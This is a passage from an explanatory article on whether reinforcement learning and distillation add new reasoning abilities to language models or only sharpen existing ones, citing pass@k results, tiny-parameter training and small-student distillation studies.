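| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
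|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps look like sharpening, since pass@1 more than doubled while pass@256 hardly changed. The next 300 steps added 16 points to pass@1 on the training problems but only three on the new ones. Over the whole run, the number of new problems the model could solve at least once fell by about 43. If these results are typical, the model acquires its reasoning in pretraining, and reinforcement learning makes it more reliable but somewhat less varied.

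Yue and colleagues also measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average −log p over a solution's tokens, where p is the probability the base model gives each token. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity, like the solutions the base model tends to write.

This is weaker evidence than the pass@k results. It covers only two AIME problems, and perplexity is an average over the whole solution, so it can be low even if the base model would almost never take one crucial step. A single token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only about 1.4%.

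### Right answers reached by guessing

A random guess at an AIME answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, but 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time (1 − 0.999^1024). A base model could therefore catch up with its trained version partly through luck when k, the number of attempts per problem, is large.

Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether the base model had reached its correct answers by luck. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 GSM8K problems that the model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On similarly hard AIME problems they found one for five of six, leaving out a seventh because its solution was unclear. Luck doesn't explain most of these cases, but the AIME sample is tiny.

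In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the check on a much larger scale. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. An eight-billion-parameter model judged each chain of thought several times.

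When only the final answer had to be correct, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The two models differed little on MATH-500, where the base model could already reach most answers with correct reasoning in a few attempts, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers were too different from the training problems, which were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

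The AIME results weaken the case for pure sharpening, but they depend on the judge. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and got similar results whether they required one, most or all of the verdicts to be favourable. However, their definition of correct reasoning includes completeness, so a base model that skips steps could fail even if its method is right. Part of the gap may therefore come from how fully each model writes out its work.

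They also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts at a problem use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest use flawed reasoning, which gives it 20% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus this average, so sound attempts have an average advantage of 0.9 − 0.48 = 0.42 and flawed ones 0.2 − 0.48 = −0.28. Training therefore tends to favour sound reasoning, although it also reinforces flawed attempts that reach the right answer by luck.

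This argument is compatible with sharpening, because training can only favour sound attempts if the model already makes some. In Wen and colleagues' own training run, sound reasoning on AIME 2024 improved within the first 20 steps. Such a quick change looks more like bringing out an existing ability than building one. Late in the run, many right answers to the easier training questions still came with flawed reasoning.

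### Problems the base model never solves

A fall in pass@256 doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new, because it may have learned to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why losses are likely. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of eight training attempts. If its true success rate is 1/8, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 1, so further practice can barely raise it. The practice can still make the model's approaches more alike, and the model may then lose rare solutions to other problems.

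Researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same problems 20 times. Between the fifth round and the twentieth, the average share of problems it solved in a single attempt on two hard tests (pass@1) rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but more problems went from solved to unsolved. Chance could account for some of these changes, since a model with a constant 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in 23% of sets of 256 attempts.

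Another experiment's result is harder to attribute to chance. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight training attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Eight failures would provide no training signal under the method used to train Limite, because every attempt's reward would equal the group's average. Chen and colleagues scored a wrong answer as −1, and training evidently made the failed approaches less likely and others more likely.

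*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise recommends counting the problems that the base model solved but the trained model does not. It found that much of the advantage of its own training method came from avoiding such losses.

A teacher can help with problems on which every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, worked with five models of seven or eight billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they:

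1. made up to 256 attempts at each training problem to find out how hard it was for the current model;
2. fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems that it solved very rarely or not at all;
3. ran reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

Average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Each AIME problem solved adds 1.1 points to this average, so the gain equals about nine more AIME problems. The models could evidently solve more problems after training, but not all of the gain can be attributed to reinforcement learning, because the new material came from the teacher.

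Sun and colleagues obtained a much larger change in a four-billion-parameter model, without using a teacher's solutions. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They invented the puzzles and a programming language for the factories, so the model could not have seen any solutions. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept any tape that contains a given sequence of colours, such as GGRBB.

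The base model wrote no fully working program for any of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because there were no correct programs to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. The model improved, but it still wrote almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

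The base model failed all 12,800 attempts, so its true success rate was probably below 0.03%. A rise from there to nearly 100% is hard to describe as sharpening. The model may still have built its method from familiar parts, since the puzzles resemble designing a simple machine that recognises patterns, a standard topic in computing. The training also relied on partial credit, which is easy to give for programs because a computer can run the test cases. Grading the intermediate steps of a mathematical solution takes much more work.

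Zhang and colleagues trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch, so they controlled all the training data and could more easily study when a model acquires new reasoning. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, the range covered in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the model's pass@1 but never its pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42% even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which it had almost never solved. Training on problems too far beyond the pretraining range did not have this effect.

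Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides of this debate have mostly tested different kinds of problem. Reinforcement learning sharpens what the model can already do on types of problem that pretraining covered well. When problems are slightly too hard for the model, reinforcement learning can extend what it learned in pretraining to longer solutions, although the basic operations still came from pretraining.

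Reinforcement learning also seems to teach models to combine skills only if they have already seen some examples of combined skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that were first fine-tuned on problems with two linked parts then learned, through reinforcement learning, to solve problems with three to five parts. Models without any two-part examples made no progress, even though they could do each part separately. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on two separate maths skills usually failed when a problem required both, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

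### What sixteen trained parameters can change

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities, it might need to change very little in the model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how little. Their method leaves all the original parameters fixed and trains a handful of new ones:

1. For each large grid of parameters in the model (a weight matrix, W), find the two input patterns that it amplifies most and the outputs they produce.
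2. Pick a few random ways of altering how those inputs feed into those outputs, and keep them fixed.
3. Use reinforcement learning to adjust only the numbers v_1, ..., v_u, which set the strength of each alteration. Several matrices can share the same numbers.

The altered matrix is

W′ = W + UΣ(v_1P_1 + ... + v_uP_u)Vᵀ,

where V holds the input patterns, U the output patterns and Σ their strengths, and each P is a fixed random matrix with two rows and two columns. A change to a single v shifts a huge number of entries across the model at once, but only in one fixed pattern.

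The title refers to a seven-billion-parameter model, which scored about 91% on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B after training on 8,523 hard problems:

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 55.0% | 2.1% |
| 16 | 80.9% | 64.0% | 3.0% |
| 252 | 85.4% | 66.4% | 13.3% |
| 504 | 86.1% | 66.6% | 16.7% |
| All 3.09 billion | 87.0% | 69.0% | 15.0% |

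Even at 32 bits each, 16 numbers take up only 64 bytes, less than the text of a typical word problem. That can't hold a set of methods for school arithmetic, so the methods must already be in the three billion fixed parameters. For this model and GSM8K, the result supports sharpening. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training only had to change its style, for example by making its answers longer.

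The size of the gain is less certain. The scores before training and after full training come from another study, and elsewhere the paper implies that the same three-billion-parameter model starts below 60% on GSM8K. If the test set-up alone can change the score that much, some of the 4.9-point rise may come from the prompt or the answer format. Taken at face value, the scores show that on GSM8K, 16 parameters provide a little under half of the gain from full training. They provide very little of it on AIME 2024, where the model needed a few hundred.

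Morris and colleagues also fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter model on worked solutions, using the same small updates. With 13 trained parameters, it scored 83%, compared with 91% after reinforcement learning. They argue that a worked solution contains many details of wording that don't matter, which the model has to learn along with the useful parts. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, but all of it concerns whether the answer is correct.

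Tiny updates worked less well for smaller models, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for similar results. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and Wu and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models had memorised many MATH-500 questions. The method may therefore bring out remembered answers as well as general skill.

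Two other studies support the sharpening view. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat*, trained seven-billion-parameter Qwen models on 700 basic arithmetic examples, with some guidance from larger models. The GSM8K score rose from 83.1% to 88.6%, and the AIME 2025 score with ten attempts rose from 20% to 30%, a gain of three problems. Basic arithmetic examples can hardly have taught the models how to solve AIME problems. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed the probabilities of models' outputs but not how the models internally represented errors in arithmetic reasoning.

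We can infer little from this about models trained from scratch. The 124-million-parameter model that Ye and colleagues trained on generated problems started with random parameters, so it had no methods to bring out. It learned to solve the problems through training that adjusted all its parameters over billions of tokens. The 16-parameter result implies that Qwen2.5-3B acquired its methods before this reinforcement learning began, but doesn't show how much data or how many parameters that took.

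### What a small model learns from a stronger one

Distillation differs from reinforcement learning because the student model trains on a teacher model's solutions, so it can learn methods it would never have found by itself. Yue and colleagues found that a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well ahead of its base model even when both had many attempts at each problem. They conclude that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, can extend a model's reasoning.

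The student may also be copying a style. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that the tokens most affected by fine-tuning on a strong teacher's solutions were mainly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". Style and method are hard to separate, because writing "wait", though useless on its own, may lead the model to check its last step. A student that has learned to try several approaches in one long answer could also do better at every k without knowing any new mathematics.

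Li and colleagues fine-tuned ten student models on solutions that teacher models wrote for the 7,500 training problems in MATH. They compared training on short solutions with training on the long, exploratory ones of a reasoning model, both from teachers with 32 billion parameters. They also compared two ordinary Qwen2.5 teachers, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 72 billion. The table gives average scores on five maths tests for seven of the students.

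| Student | Short solutions | Long solutions | 3-billion teacher | 72-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.5% | 14.8% | 20.4% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.5% | 15.8% | 18.5% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.2% | 27.0% | 33.0% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.4% | 40.3% | 39.4% | 39.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.1% | 32.5% | 31.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% | 48.9% |
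| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.3% | 73.0% | 53.0% | 59.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models of up to three billion parameters do not consistently benefit from long solutions or large teachers. The results for long solutions support this, although the difference for Llama-3.2-3B is negligible. The evidence about large teachers is weaker. Each model made one attempt per question, and a single AIME question is worth almost 0.7 points in the average, so small differences may be due to chance. Only the two smallest students did noticeably worse with the larger teacher.

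The long solutions seem to have caused trouble partly because the student models couldn't control them. In one example, a three-billion-parameter student kept repeating itself and never stopped. Training Qwen2.5-3B on one part long solutions to four parts short ones raised its average score to 45.9%, higher than training on either kind alone. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics also had less difficulty with long solutions than a general model of the same size. Li and colleagues suspect that small students often lack the mathematical knowledge to follow a strong teacher.

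Later results suggest that the limit has more to do with preparation and the amount of data than with size. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025), which appeared a month after Li and colleagues' paper, reported that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 39.3% on AIME 2024 after training on distilled solutions and then by reinforcement learning. Liquid AI's 1.3-billion-parameter model, which improved substantially on AIME 2025 through distillation, learned from about 600 times as many different solutions as Li and colleagues' student models.

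Distillation also seems to account for most of Limite's gain on AIME 2026. Its teacher, VibeThinker-3B, was a small model, as Li and colleagues advise, but its solutions were long. Limite's pretraining was mostly mathematical, so distillation may have brought out methods it had already learned, taught it new ones, or both. Giving the pre-distillation model several hundred attempts at each problem would help to show how much it could already do.
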